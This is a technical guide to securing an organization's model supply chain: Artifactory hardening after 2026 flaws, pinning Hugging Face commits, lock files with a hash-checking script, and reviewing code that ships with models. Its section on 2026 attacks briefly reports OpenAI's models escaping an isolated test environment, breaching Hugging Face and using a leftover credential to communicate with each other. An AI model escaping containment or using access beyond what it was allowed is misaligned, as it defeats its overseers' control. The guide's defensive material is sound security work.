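JFrog changed how Artifactory arranges Hugging Face files and deprecated the old layout as of June 2026. Repositories created since version 7.111 use the new layout, and administrators have to migrate older repositories to keep them fully working. JFrog says the migration takes one action in the administration menu, with no downtime, and that nearly all its customers have done it.

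Going back is riskier. Artifactory takes a snapshot before it migrates, and restoring the old layout deletes anything added since, including newly promoted models. It makes sense to pause promotions until some test loads work on the new layout. Organizations that copy their registry between sites also have to migrate every site before they restart copying, because the two layouts are incompatible.

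### Attacks on Artifactory in 2026

A registry concentrates risk, since anyone who controls it can change what every production server loads. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models found previously unknown flaws in a self-hosted Artifactory server, got from an isolated environment to the internet, and went on to breach Hugging Face. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) reports that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. When outbound traffic is blocked for every machine except the registry proxy, a flaw in the proxy can give every machine behind it a route to the internet.

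ToolsLib (2026), citing the news site BleepingComputer, reports eight flaws that JFrog fixed in its July release and credited to OpenAI. JFrog listed 13 Artifactory flaws on 27 July, nine of them fixed in that release. Four of the 13 could make the server send requests to addresses it had no reason to contact. JFrog said an attacker could combine several of the flaws into a critical attack if the server allowed anonymous access (use without an account).

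JFrog published 29 more flaws on 12 and 25 August. One let an attacker without an account put untrusted content into the cache. Another let a user change the information that Artifactory keeps about a package without changing its files (Mascellino, 2026, *JFrog Artifactory Flaws Enable Software Supply Chain Attacks*). The security company Oligo demonstrated the second attack with software packages, not models, but it shows that users may not receive the registry's files even when those files are unchanged.

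On 28 August JFrog disclosed a worse flaw, CVE-2026-82329 (CVE numbers are public identifiers for software flaws). In Artifactory's default configuration, anyone who could reach the server over the network could become an administrator without a password. MITRE's *CVE-2026-82329* (2026), the official record, rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10 and lists the attack as one that criminals can automate, so a small organization can't count on being too obscure to attack.

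JFrog released fixes the same day. On Monday 31 August attackers broke into a server run by OpenInfra Europe, which supports open-source software for data centers. Nobody noticed until 15 September, when the server refused access to a legitimate user (Zorz, 2026, *OpenInfra Europe's JFrog Artifactory instance breached, packages potentially compromised*). OpenInfra Europe told users to stop using anything they had downloaded from the server since 28 August. The security company watchTowr had reported attacks on 1 September (SC Media, *JFrog Artifactory flaw exploited days after patch release*). The next day the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalog of flaws that attackers are known to use.

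JFrog lists only eight Artifactory flaws for all of 2024, but 43 for the period from 27 July to 28 August 2026. The number probably rose because OpenAI's discoveries led more people to look for flaws, most of which had probably been there for some time. Rival products may have similar flaws that nobody has looked for as hard.

### Running the registry safely

OpenInfra Europe had three days to patch, and two of them fell on a weekend. An organization that runs its own registry needs someone who receives JFrog's security notices and can act on a Saturday. If nobody can, the safest response is to disconnect the server until Monday. Production services can keep running on the copies they hold, and researchers lose access to new models for a couple of days. The entry in CISA's catalog appeared two days after the OpenInfra break-in, so waiting for it would have been too slow.

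JFrog supports each Artifactory version for 18 months, and versions 7.104 and older appear in neither the list of affected versions nor the list of fixed ones (Bissett, 2026, *JFrog Patched Every Supported Artifactory Branch in a Day*). Anyone still running one of these older versions should upgrade instead of assuming it is safe. The oldest branch with a fix, 7.111, loses support on 23 October 2026.

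Installing the fix doesn't remove an attacker who already has access. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that watchTowr saw attackers creating administrator tokens, which may keep working after the upgrade. An organization whose server was exposed should cancel and reissue its tokens, look for unfamiliar accounts and compare the stored models with their recorded hashes.

Nobody should be able to reach the registry from the public internet. Staff at home can connect through the organization's private network. Keeping the registry off the public internet would have blocked strangers scanning for the August flaw, though not an attacker who had already taken over a laptop inside the network. TecnoAndroid's *JFrog Artifactory sotto attacco* reports that the security company Wiz found between 49% and 62% of the Artifactory servers it could reach were vulnerable to at least one of three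 recent flaws. The group should also let the proxy contact only the hub and the servers that deliver its files, which would make a flaw that sends requests elsewhere much less useful to an attacker.

Anonymous access should be off. That is the default, but an administrator might turn it on to save researchers from setting up tokens. Patching is just as urgent with anonymous access off, because one of the August flaws affected those servers too. CISA added that flaw and one from July to its catalog on 11 September (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)*, 2026).

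The promotion scripts need credentials that no other part of the system holds. Keeping them from the checking process matters most, because that process opens untrusted files and an attacker could take it over. If it could write to the production registry, the attacker could replace every model there. Even if it can only read quarantine, the attacker can falsify the result of the check, so a person should still approve production models. The group should also delete credentials it no longer needs. JFrog says that in the July incident, OpenAI's agents used a leftover upload credential to share information with each other.

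Promotion should never replace an existing version. In an Artifactory local repository, uploading a version that already exists overwrites the earlier one, and Artifactory can't restore it. Artifactory rejects such an upload if the account lacks the "Delete/Overwrite" permission, so the account that runs the promotion scripts shouldn't have it.

As a last check, the machine that loads the model should hash each file before opening it and compare the result with the value recorded at approval. This would catch files that someone swapped in the registry or cache. The group should keep the approved hashes outside the registry, such as in a code repository where a second person has to approve changes, because an attacker who controls the registry could otherwise change both the file and its expected hash. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a 140-gigabyte model takes a little over two minutes.

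A group of 40 may reasonably decide that running its own registry server is too much work. It could use the cloud version of Artifactory, which JFrog patches itself. JFrog told cloud customers that they didn't need to act on the August flaw. The group would still have to manage tokens, promotion and hashes. It could also use a shared folder that only the promotion script can write to, since Hugging Face's library can load a model from a folder as easily as from a hub. The group would then have far less software to patch, but would lose the search page, automatic caching and per-model permissions.

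## Fixing exactly which files are used

An internal registry can hold several versions of one model, and a researcher's laptop may still have older ones cached. The code that loads a model therefore has to request an exact version, and a program has to check that the right files arrived.

### Names, branches and tags

A load call fetches the `main` branch unless the user changes the `revision` setting. According to Hugging Face, this setting accepts a branch, tag, pull request or commit, but only a commit always refers to the same files.

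A branch moves whenever the publisher adds a change. A tag is a label, such as `v1.0`, that the publisher attaches to one commit. It looks permanent, but the publisher or a thief using the publisher's account can move it to a different commit. Rule *B615* in Bandit, a program that scans Python code for security mistakes, flags `revision="v1.0.0"` as well as `revision="main"` and recommends a commit instead. Few models have tags. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) found just over 550 models with tagged releases among about 380,000 on the hub in November 2023.

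A pull request is a proposed change that the publisher may not have accepted. A script that requests `refs/pr/1` loads the proposer's files under the publisher's name. A commit copied from a forum post may also come from a pull request, so a reviewer should confirm that it appears in the history of `main`.

Publishers often change a model's files. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) examined 52,227 language models and found changes to the weight files in 32.81% of them and to code files in 1.58%. Some of those changes may have been first uploads spread over several commits, so the share of models whose weights changed after people began using them could be lower. A model's name can also pass to a new owner, as the attacks on cloud catalogs showed.

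A download from a branch can mix files from two versions of a model. A forum answer, *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, explains that `snapshot_download` looks up the branch once and takes every file from the commit it finds. Functions that fetch one file at a time don't always do this. If the publisher updates the model between two requests, the user could get the old configuration with the new weights.

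### From a commit to each file

A commit is a saved state of the whole repository, and its name is a hash of 40 characters. Git, the version control system behind the hub's repositories, builds that hash in layers. For the research group's model, with invented names, the layers look like this:

```
commit
└── file tree
    ├── config.json             SHA-1 of the contents
    ├── modeling_assistant.py   SHA-1 of the contents
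    ├── tokenizer.json          SHA-1 of the contents
    └── pytorch_model.bin       SHA-1 of a small pointer file
                                └── SHA-256 and size of the weights
```

1. Git computes a SHA-1 hash for each small file. SHA-1 is an older hash function than SHA-256 and gives a shorter value.

2. Git handles large files badly, so an extension called Git LFS (Large File Storage) keeps the 16 gigabytes of weights elsewhere. The repository holds a short text file in their place, which gives the SHA-256 hash of the weights and their size in bytes. Git hashes this pointer file like any other small file.

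3. The file tree lists every file name with its hash, and Git hashes the list.

4. The commit contains the tree's hash, the hash of the previous commit, the author, the date and a message. Git hashes all of this to get the commit's name.

If someone changes a single number in the weights, the SHA-256 hash of the weights changes. The pointer file contains that hash, so the hashes of the pointer file, the tree and the commit change too. Nobody can put different weights into an existing commit without changing the commit's hash.

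Two commits with different hashes can contain identical files, because a commit's hash also depends on its date and message. To find out whether an update changed the weights, a reviewer has to compare the hashes of the weight files. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* shows that the local cache names small files by their SHA-1 hash and LFS files by their SHA-256 hash, so these hashes are easy to get.

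Researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a dishonest publisher could in principle prepare a harmless file and a harmful one that share a hash. Such an attack on a model is unlikely, and an organization can rule it out by recording its own SHA-256 hash for every file, including the small ones.

### What a matching hash proves

A matching SHA-256 hash rules out a faulty transfer, a tampered cache and a later change by the publisher.

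A matching hash doesn't show that the publisher is honest or that the first download was clean. If an organization recorded its hashes from a model with a backdoor, every server that passed the check would have the same backdoor. Downloading the model again over a different network can help a little. If the two copies match, nobody tampered with just one of them on the way, but both could still contain whatever the publisher put there.

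Identical files can also behave differently. A new version of the loading library may handle the tokenizer another way, and different hardware may round numbers differently. An organization that wants the same answers has to fix the software versions as well as the files.

### A lock file for the research group's model

A lock file records the exact version and hash of everything a program depends on. Package managers such as npm already use them for ordinary software. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, point out that nothing equivalent binds a model's name to a verified hash, so the group has to write its own. This one uses invented values, shortened to fit:

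```json
{
  "repository": "example-lab/assistant-8b",
  "commit": "7c1e0b52...",
  "files": {
    "config.json":           {"bytes": 1204,        "sha256": "9ae1..."},
    "modeling_assistant.py": {"bytes": 58310,       "sha256": "03bf..."},
    "pytorch_model.bin":     {"bytes": 16060556376, "sha256": "c47d..."},
    "tokenizer.json":        {"bytes": 9085657,     "sha256": "51f8..."},
    "tokenizer_config.json": {"bytes": 2310,        "sha256": "e60a..."},
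    "chat_template.jinja":   {"bytes": 4614,        "sha256": "7b92..."}
  }
}
```

The real file needs all 40 characters of the commit and all 64 of each hash. A script can write it while the model is in quarantine, and a second person then approves it. The following program runs before the model loads, and the service starts only if it finishes without an error:

```python
import hashlib, json, sys
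from pathlib import Path

lock = json.loads(Path("assistant-8b.lock.json").read_text())
folder = Path("/models/assistant-8b") / lock["commit"]

found = {p.relative_to(folder).as_posix()
         for p in folder.rglob("*") if p.is_file()}
if found != set(lock["files"]):
    sys.exit(f"Missing or unexpected: {found ^ set(lock['files'])}")

for name, want in lock["files"].items():
    path = folder / name
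    with open(path, "rb") as f:
        digest = hashlib.file_digest(f, "sha256").hexdigest()
    if (path.stat().st_size, digest) != (want["bytes"], want["sha256"]):
        sys.exit(f"{name} does not match the lock file")
```

The program looks for extra files as well as altered ones, because Transformers loads safetensors files over pickles by default. If someone added a `model.safetensors` to the folder, the library would load it instead of the pickle that the group had checked. The service has to load the model from this folder, not by its name on the hub. The service's account should be able to read the folder but not write to it, or an attacker who controlled the service could swap a file between the check and the load.

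*ASCENT* (2026), a paper on language models that read long texts, uses a similar arrangement. The researchers fixed a commit for each model, and for most they also recorded the size and SHA-256 hash of every shard (one of the files that make up a large model's weights). Every program hashes the shards again before loading them and stops if a hash doesn't match. The entry for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, has a commit beginning a09a35458c70 and four shards totaling 15,231,271,888 bytes. Three older models have a commit but no list of shards. For those, the researchers saved the hashes of the loaded files with the results, which would reveal a wrong file afterwards but wouldn't stop it from loading.

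Hugging Face's `hf cache verify` command compares local files with the hub's checksums, which is useful for a quick check on a laptop. A lock file is better for production, because checking files against it doesn't depend on the checksums the hub returns and works on servers that can't reach the hub.

### What a pinned commit leaves out

Pinning means requesting one exact version. The group's lock file covers one repository, but a running service often loads files from other places too.

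*Base models.* Some fine-tuned models contain only a small add-on file, called an adapter, and the name of the base model it modifies. Pinning the adapter doesn't pin the base. Fine-tuned models that include all their own weights don't have this problem. In one project that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the code loads the base and the adapter with separate calls, so each call needs its own commit. Finding the base can take some work. According to *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, 29.6% of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face name a base model. Many of the others were probably trained from scratch, so the figure doesn't show how many publishers left the base out. A base may also have a base of its own. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 95 developers who use models from the hub, and 31.4% traced a model's origins further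 back than its immediate parent.

When `config.json` points to Python files in another repository, the `revision` setting applies only to the model's own repository. Transformers has a separate setting for the outside code, `code_revision`, which defaults to `main`. Anyone who sets only `revision` therefore runs whatever code is currently on the other repository's `main` branch. Copying the code into the internal registry and changing `config.json` to point there solves this, though the edited `config.json` then needs a new hash. The group's model doesn't have this problem because its modeling file is in the same repository as its weights, so one commit covers both.

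*Tokenizers.* The tokenizer loads through a separate call, so a developer can easily pin the model and forget the tokenizer. The change history of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Castaño and colleagues use as an example, includes tokenizer updates. A new tokenizer used with old weights may split text differently from the one the model was trained with, and it can also bring in a new chat template. Loading the model and tokenizer from the checked folder avoids both problems.

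*Container images.* An image tag such as `latest` can point to a different image later, just as a branch can point to a different commit. Brandes gives `ubuntu:latest` as an example of a name that doesn't identify something reliably enough for a sensitive use. Requesting an image by its digest, a SHA-256 hash, fixes the software inside it. But a program inside the image can still download a model when it starts, so the group has to pin the image and the model separately.

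Some programs download models by name and don't let the user specify a commit. Nguyen and colleagues show a helper function, `yolo_detector`, that downloads and opens a model, so a developer who calls it never sees the download. Ollama uses its own names and tags, but the group can compare the hashes in Ollama's manifest with approved ones. Some storage doesn't keep versions. Files in Hugging Face's Storage Buckets, for example, can change without leaving a commit, so a model from a bucket needs a copy in the registry and a hash of every file.

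The quickest way to find these gaps is to start the service on a clean machine with an empty cache, a copy of the checked folder and no network access. If the service fails, the error message usually includes the name of the file it tried to fetch. The cache has to be empty because the service could otherwise load an old copy of a missing file, which would hide the problem.

### How often code pins a version

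In the best direct measurement, Yasmin and colleagues found that 47 of 401 open-source projects (12%) specified a model version. They counted any `revision` setting and any version tag in PyTorch Hub, so the share that pinned a commit is at most 12% and could be far smaller. All 47 put the version in the code, and none recorded it in a configuration file or in the documentation. The projects were functional applications with at least 100 stars on GitHub, as they stood in February 2024. Large companies may be more careful in their private code, and practice may have improved since then.

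Nguyen and colleagues looked for checks on model files in 1,156 Python files from 817 projects that used models flagged by Protect AI's scanner. None of the recurring patterns they extracted from the code included a hash check or any verification of where the model came from. Some of the code ran a test before loading, but only to choose a model or see whether a copy was already in the cache. The method finds common patterns, so it would miss a check that only a few projects had written. Projects that use flagged models may also be less careful than others. Still, the result suggests that few projects use a lock file for models.

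Organizations can make pinning the default. An organization could run Bandit on every code change to catch the missing revisions that its rule recognizes, and keep the commits it pins in one place. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_retriever.utils.hf_model_registry* shows a table that matches each model's name with a revision, and a function that looks the name up. By default, the function stops with an error if the model isn't in the table. If a developer turns this strict mode off, the function logs a warning and uses `main` instead. A production service should leave strict mode on, because nobody may read the warning.

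### Publisher signatures

A hash shows that two files match, and a signature shows who vouched for them. The publisher signs with a private key that only it holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Hugging Face supports signing commits with GPG, a widely used signing program. The signature on a commit covers the tree's hash, and therefore every file in the repository at that commit, including the weights.

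Signatures are most useful when a new version appears. Once the group has approved a version and recorded its hashes, checking the signature again adds little. An update has no recorded hash to check against, and someone who stole the publisher's hub password could upload anything, but they couldn't sign it without also stealing the publisher's signing key. The group has to know in advance which key to expect, since anyone can create one under any name. It could record the key in the lock file and treat an unsigned update from a publisher that normally signs as a reason to stop and ask why. A valid signature doesn't show that a model is safe, because the publisher could have signed a harmful one.

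Signed commits were rare when Jiang and colleagues counted them in 2022, and a count for 2026 is hard to find. An organization that refused every unsigned model would probably have very few left to use. On Brandes's scale, an unsigned model can still get the top score for identity if its version is fixed and backed by checksum verification and registry controls, both of which the organization can provide itself.

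### Updating a pinned model

A pinned model doesn't receive its publisher's fixes. Castaño and colleagues list commits that a user could miss this way. One for Falcon-40B is titled "Move to in-library checkpoint (for real this time)", which suggests that users could then load the model with the library's own code. A group that stayed on the earlier commit might have kept running the publisher's Python files. Another commit added a safetensors file to a compressed version of the Vicuna model, with the message "Safetensor added. Use this."

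Nobody appears to have measured how many pinned models miss an important fix, but developers tend to leave models unchanged. Banyongrakkul and colleagues compared successive releases of 323 open-source projects and found a change of model in 406 of 2,814 cases (14%), a third of the rate for software libraries. Developers most often said they made the change to add a feature.

Baseten's *Pinning ML model revisions for compatibility and security*, from a company that hosts models, argues that pinning isn't always necessary. It recommends pinning when a model needs `trust_remote_code`, when someone is evaluating a model's performance, or when security rules require it. Those cases cover both of the research group's uses. Even for a casual experiment, adding a commit takes one line, and a model that somebody uses for a few weeks is unlikely to miss much. Keeping a production model up to date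 takes more work. The group could use this routine:

1. Every three months, someone compares the pinned commit with the latest one on `main` and reads the messages in between. A security notice about the model triggers the same check at once.

2. If an update looks worthwhile, the script fetches the new commit into quarantine and writes a new lock file. Comparing the two lock files shows which files changed. Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* explains that a file with the same hash in both versions doesn't need downloading again, so an update that leaves the weights alone transfers very little.

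3. A reviewer reads the differences in the text files. The table below gives the checks for each kind of change.

4. The group runs the acceptance test on the old and new versions with the same software and hardware, so that any difference in the results comes from the model's files.

5. One server switches to the new version for a few days before the others follow.

6. The old files, lock file and container image stay in the registry until the new version has run without trouble for a month. To go back, the group changes the production setting to the old lock file and restarts the servers. Someone should try this before it is needed. If the update fixed a security flaw, going back restores the flaw, and switching the service off may be safer.

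| What changed | What the group does | New model? |
|---|---|---|
| README only | Check for new license terms or warnings | No |
| Configuration, tokenizer or chat template | Read the changes and run the full acceptance test | No |
| Python code | Review the code again, then run the full test | No |
| Weight files, but not the numbers in them | Compare the numbers in isolation, then run a short test | No |
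| The learned numbers | Repeat the whole approval process | Yes |

A model should count as new when its learned numbers, called weights, change, even if the publisher keeps the name. A reviewer can read a change to a template, but nobody can tell how a model will behave by seeing which of its eight billion weights changed. The earlier test results no longer apply, and new training data may raise new license questions. Splitting the weights into more files or converting them to safetensors doesn't make a new model if every number stays the same.

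Compressing a model changes its weights, so each compressed copy the group makes needs its own lock file and the full acceptance test. The publisher and license stay the same, so they don't need another review.

After an update, an adapter trained on the old weights may work badly with the new ones, so the group has to retrain it or keep the old base model for it. The group can find the affected adapters in the inventory's list of models derived from each original.

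## Deciding what to do with code that ships with a model

A pinned commit means the research group's servers run the same `modeling_assistant.py` every time, but someone still has to decide whether they should run it at all.

### Why new architectures come with Python files

The settings in `config.json` can only describe model parts that the loading library already has. If a model uses a part the library lacks, such as a new way of encoding word order, the publisher has to supply Python files that implement it.

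Some code that ships with a model later becomes unnecessary. Siddiq and colleagues use DeepSeek-R1 as their example of remote code because its repository has a Python file that defines a class called `DeepseekV3Config`. According to Hugging Face, Transformers now includes a class with the same name, so a user with a current version can probably load the model with `trust_remote_code` off. Someone who copies an old line of code that turns the setting on may still run the repository's version.

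The setting is either on or off for the whole load. Turning it on lets the library run the repository's Python files, anything those files import, and any code that `auto_map` points to elsewhere. The code runs with the permissions of the account that started the program, so on a production server it can access customers' messages and anything else the service can reach.

The danger continues after loading, because the modeling file runs again for every piece of text the model produces. Malicious code in it could copy customers' messages or change the answer when a particular phrase appears.

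If a user doesn't set `trust_remote_code`, Transformers may ask whether to run the code, with "no" as the default. Some tools avoid the question by turning the setting on in advance. SemanticDiff's *model-conversion : add trust_remote_code for orig model run* shows the developers of llama.cpp doing this in scripts that run a publisher's original model. An organization searching for the setting should therefore check the tools it has downloaded as well as code its staff have written.

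### Custom code on five hubs

Siddiq and colleagues looked for repositories that had a `custom_code` tag or Python files with certain names, such as those beginning with `modeling_`. They also compared the hubs' safeguards as of October 2025.

| Hub | Repositories with custom code | Checks on uploads | Warnings about code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 of 2,107,935 (1.74%) | Automated scans of every upload | Banners and file badges |
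| OpenCSG | 6,165 of 192,556 (3.20%) | None documented | None documented |
| ModelScope | 3,193 of 68,736 (4.65%) | None documented | Only after download |
| OpenMMLab | 16 of 16 | Maintainers review each contribution | None documented |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 of 26 | None documented | A prompt before running code |

None of the five fully isolates custom code when a model loads. Digregorio and colleagues note that PyTorch Hub's loading function accepts any public GitHub repository, so its users can run code from outside the hub's own 26 repositories.

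The percentages are upper estimates of how many models need custom code, because a repository can contain Python files that the library no longer requires. The total of about 45,000 probably includes some models more than once. OpenCSG gained 3,863 of its repositories in August 2024, soon after it added a feature for copying models from other hubs.

Custom code is more common among the models that organizations are likely to want. About 64% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code were for generating text. The number of new repositories with custom code peaked at 4,898 in April 2025, the month Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen 3.

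### Weak code and malicious code

Weak code contains mistakes that an attacker might exploit, while malicious code is written to do harm. Siddiq and colleagues looked for weak code with three static analyzers, programs that check code without running it. They looked for malicious code with YARA, which searches files for patterns found in known malware. Before using either, they narrowed 128,487 Python files to the 67,009 that loading a model could reach.

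These are the results for Hugging Face:

| Tool | Repositories flagged | Commonest finding |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 2,824 (7.70%) | `assert` statements (78% of findings) |
| Semgrep | 1,691 (4.60%) | Unsafe loading of stored data, such as pickles (65% of classified weaknesses) |
| CodeQL | 1,894 (5.16%) | Comparisons that could leak a secret through their timing (98% of alerts) |
| YARA | 2,562 (6.98%) | The signature of a 3D graphics file format (83% of matches) |

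Most of these alerts are not alarming. An `assert` statement stops a program when a condition is false and rarely gives an attacker anything to use. Siddiq and colleagues interpret the 34,132 timing alerts as a sign of poor security habits, but many may be false alarms, as may Bandit's 10,097 warnings about passwords written into the code. Language model code is full of variables named "token", which there means a piece of text but in most other software means a password-like secret.

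Other findings matter more. Semgrep found 494 uses of `eval`, which runs text as code. Bandit found 3,803 downloads from the hub that didn't specify a fixed version. A modeling file that contains such a download can fetch something new each time it runs, even if the organization has pinned the file itself.

YARA's most common matches were file formats and references to virtual machines, which Siddiq and colleagues did not treat as clear evidence of malware. The repositories may still contain malicious code, because a few lines of ordinary Python can send a machine's stored cloud keys to a web address without matching any known signature. The researchers also ran ClamAV, PickleScan and two other scanners on the repositories, and none reported anything in the code that runs at load time. These tools mainly examine stored model files, so their clean results are weak evidence that the Python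 files are safe. The number of malicious repositories among the 45,000 is unknown.

### Five possible policies

| Policy | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid any repository that contains Python files or an `auto_map` entry | Flaws in the loading software | Loses some models that the library could load without the extra code |
| Allow only architectures built into the library, and ignore the repository's code | Flaws in the loading software | New architectures have to wait for library support |
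| Copy the code in-house and review it | Harmful code that the reviewer misses | One to two days or so for each architecture |
| Run the code only in isolation | Altered results, and theft of any data the isolated machine holds if it has a way out | Setting up separate machines |
| Allow code from named publishers | Stolen accounts and careless publishers | Little |

A complete ban would exclude under 2% of the models on Hugging Face, but these include some of the newest. It could also push staff toward the private workarounds that developers described in online posts. Allowing only models whose architectures are built into the library is nearly as strict but excludes fewer models. Users already trust the library's code, so loading a model this way doesn't require trusting another author.

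A small organization can't read all the code that ships with models, and a well-known laboratory has a reputation to protect, so it is reasonable to use publishers' reputations to choose which code to review first. But reputation is a poor reason to skip the review, because it gives no protection if a publisher's account is stolen. An organization that does trust publishers should at least pin the code to a commit, which Hugging Face recommends as an extra layer of security.

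The research group could make built-in architectures the default, run other models' code only on isolated machines during experiments, and require an in-house copy of that code before production. It would then review only the models that had proved useful in experiments. The promotion script can enforce the production rule by rejecting any model folder that contains a Python file or an `auto_map` entry.

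### Copying the code in-house

The group's modeling file defines both the configuration class and the model class. It is 58,310 bytes, or about 1,450 lines if lines average 40 characters. Someone should first check whether the current version of Transformers supports the architecture, since upgrading would be much less work than copying the code. If it doesn't, the group can copy the code as follows.

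1. A script takes the modeling file from quarantine at the pinned commit. It also collects every other repository file that the modeling file imports, and records a separate commit for anything from a second repository.

2. A reviewer compares the file with the most similar one in Transformers, because publishers often start by copying an existing model. This shows which lines are new. The reviewer reads those closely, then searches the whole file for things a model has no reason to do, such as connecting to the internet, starting other programs, reading environment variables or using `eval`. Lines outside any function need particular care because they run as soon as Python imports the file. So does any condition that depends on one particular word, which could be a backdoor written as code.

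3. A developer puts the reviewed file into a small Python package with a version number. Hugging Face warns that code copied from Transformers needs one change: imports that refer to neighboring files must refer to Transformers instead.

4. The developer registers the classes, so that the library can find them without the repository's code:

```python
from transformers import AutoConfig, AutoModelForCausalLM
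from assistant_model import AssistantConfig, AssistantForCausalLM

AutoConfig.register("assistant-8b", AssistantConfig)
AutoModelForCausalLM.register(AssistantConfig, AssistantForCausalLM)

model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "/models/assistant-8b/7c1e0b52...", trust_remote_code=False)
```

The name `assistant-8b` must match the `model_type` in both `config.json` and the configuration class, and Transformers must not already use it. The developer then deletes `auto_map` from `config.json`, removes the Python file from the model folder and updates the lock file. If a service uses vLLM, a program for serving language models, the registration has to go in a plugin. *Registering with Transformers Auto Classes for out-of-tree models*, a forum answer, explains that vLLM can start several processes, and that classes registered in the main program aren't registered in the others.

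5. The developer repeats the clean-machine test used for pinning, with `HF_HUB_OFFLINE` set and no route to the internet. This time the caches to clear include `~/.cache/huggingface/modules`, where Transformers keeps Python files from repositories.

6. On an isolated machine, the developer runs the original code and the package on the same inputs and compares the scores each gives to every possible next word. Only the imports have changed, so the scores should match exactly or very nearly. The inputs should include a long text and several texts processed together, since errors may appear only in those cases. A match means that the copying went well, but both versions would contain any backdoor the reviewer missed.

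7. The quarterly check for updates now includes the modeling file, and a reviewer reads any changes before the developer adopts them. The developer repeats step 6 after each upgrade of Transformers. If Transformers adds the architecture, the group can compare the two versions and retire its own.

The hours below are an estimate, not a measurement. They assume that a reviewer reads 200 to 400 lines an hour.

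| Task | Estimated hours |
|---|---|
| Collect the files and check for library support | 1 |
| Read the code | 4–7 |
| Package and register it | 2–4 |
| Compare outputs | 2–4 |
| Second person checks the new lines | 1–2 |
| Total | 10–18 |

Reading the code fits within the three days the group allows for security review. Fine-tuned versions of the model that keep the same architecture can use the same package, so the group does most of this work only once. A reviewer may still miss carefully hidden code, so the service should run under an account with few permissions.

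### Templates and dataset scripts

The chat template runs whether `trust_remote_code` is on or off. The group's template is 4,614 bytes, so a reviewer could read it in about half an hour. Templates normally check whether the user or the model wrote each message. A reviewer should question any condition that checks what a message contains, and any fixed text that gives the model instructions. For a GGUF file, someone has to extract the template first.

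The group can then keep the approved template in its own files and have the application use that copy. It can also run a dozen sample conversations through the template and save the resulting text, which makes accidental changes easy to find after an update. Sample conversations are unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger, so they don't replace reading the template.

Datasets can carry code too. Some have included a loading script, a Python file that downloads and arranges the data. Digregorio and colleagues cite a three-month monitoring study of Hugging Face that found several poisoned dataset scripts along with 91 malicious models. Hugging Face's `datasets` library stopped supporting these scripts in version 4.0, released in 2025, but research projects often keep older versions so that old datasets still load. Setting `trust_remote_code=False` for a model doesn't affect datasets that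 the program loads separately. The group should upgrade the library where it can and get its data in a plain format such as CSV or Parquet.

### Software that ignored the setting

Several programs that load models have run code, or saved it to disk, despite a safety setting that should have prevented it. The table lists flaws published in 2025 and 2026.

| Software | Versions affected | What happened |
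|---|---|---|
| Keras | Before 3.11.3 | Older model files bypassed `safe_mode` |
| vLLM | Before 0.11.1 | One model type ran code from a second repository |
| vLLM | 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.14.0 | Repository code ran as the server started |
| vLLM | 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.18.0 | Two model files turned the setting back on |
| Transformers, with the `kernels` package | 4.56.0 until the fix in 5.3.0 | A field in `config.json` caused outside code to run |
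| Transformers | 5.2.0 | LightGlue models took the setting from the publisher's file |
| Diffusers | Before 0.38.0 | Code in a local folder ran without permission |
| Transformers | 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 | The library saved Python files before asking |

vLLM needed three fixes because its code consulted the setting in some places and not others. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66448* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes the flaw in one model type. MITRE's *CVE-2026-22807* records the wider one at startup, which an attacker could use without sending the server a single request. The third, in OSV's *CVE-2026-27893*, was in files that neither earlier fix had changed. OSV is a public database of software flaws.

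Pluto Security found the Transformers flaw in the `kernels` row. Its *Unauthenticated remote code execution in huggingface transformers via config injection* reports that released versions contained the flaw from 29 August 2025 to 4 March 2026, and that an ordinary load call was enough to trigger it. The `kernels` package is optional, but eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* describes it as common on machines with graphics processors, which most groups use to run models. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes the LightGlue case, in which the publisher's `config.json` could override the user's refusal.

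Loading from a local folder did not prevent these attacks. The vLLM startup flaw applied to local folders as well as hub repositories. Diffusers checked for permission inside its download function, so a model already on disk skipped the check, as OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) explains. The fix moved the check to the point where all outside code loads. Transformers' custom text generation feature also treated code in a local folder as trusted, until the change in SemanticDiff's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`*. An internal registry that stores unreviewed Python files next to the weights would have left its users exposed to all three flaws.

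The flaw in the last row doesn't run any code by itself. CERT Coordination Center's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) warns that the saved file stays in the cache even if the user refuses permission, and that a later, trusted load might run it. On 1 September 2026, the center knew of no patch. It recommended inspecting or clearing the module cache regularly.

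When Digregorio and colleagues reported the Keras flaw, Google's security team replied that it would not treat `safe_mode` as a security boundary, though the Keras developers fixed the flaw. Given the record above, `trust_remote_code=False` deserves the same caution. Most of the flaws in the table would not have let outside code run if the model folder had contained no Python files or `auto_map` entry and the server had had no route to the internet.

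## Opening untrusted files safely and converting them

The research group has replaced its model's Python file with a reviewed package, but the weights are still in a pickle file, which can run code when opened. Someone has to open it at least once to extract the weights. The group can do this where hostile code could do little harm, copy the weights into a safetensors file, and use that file from then on.

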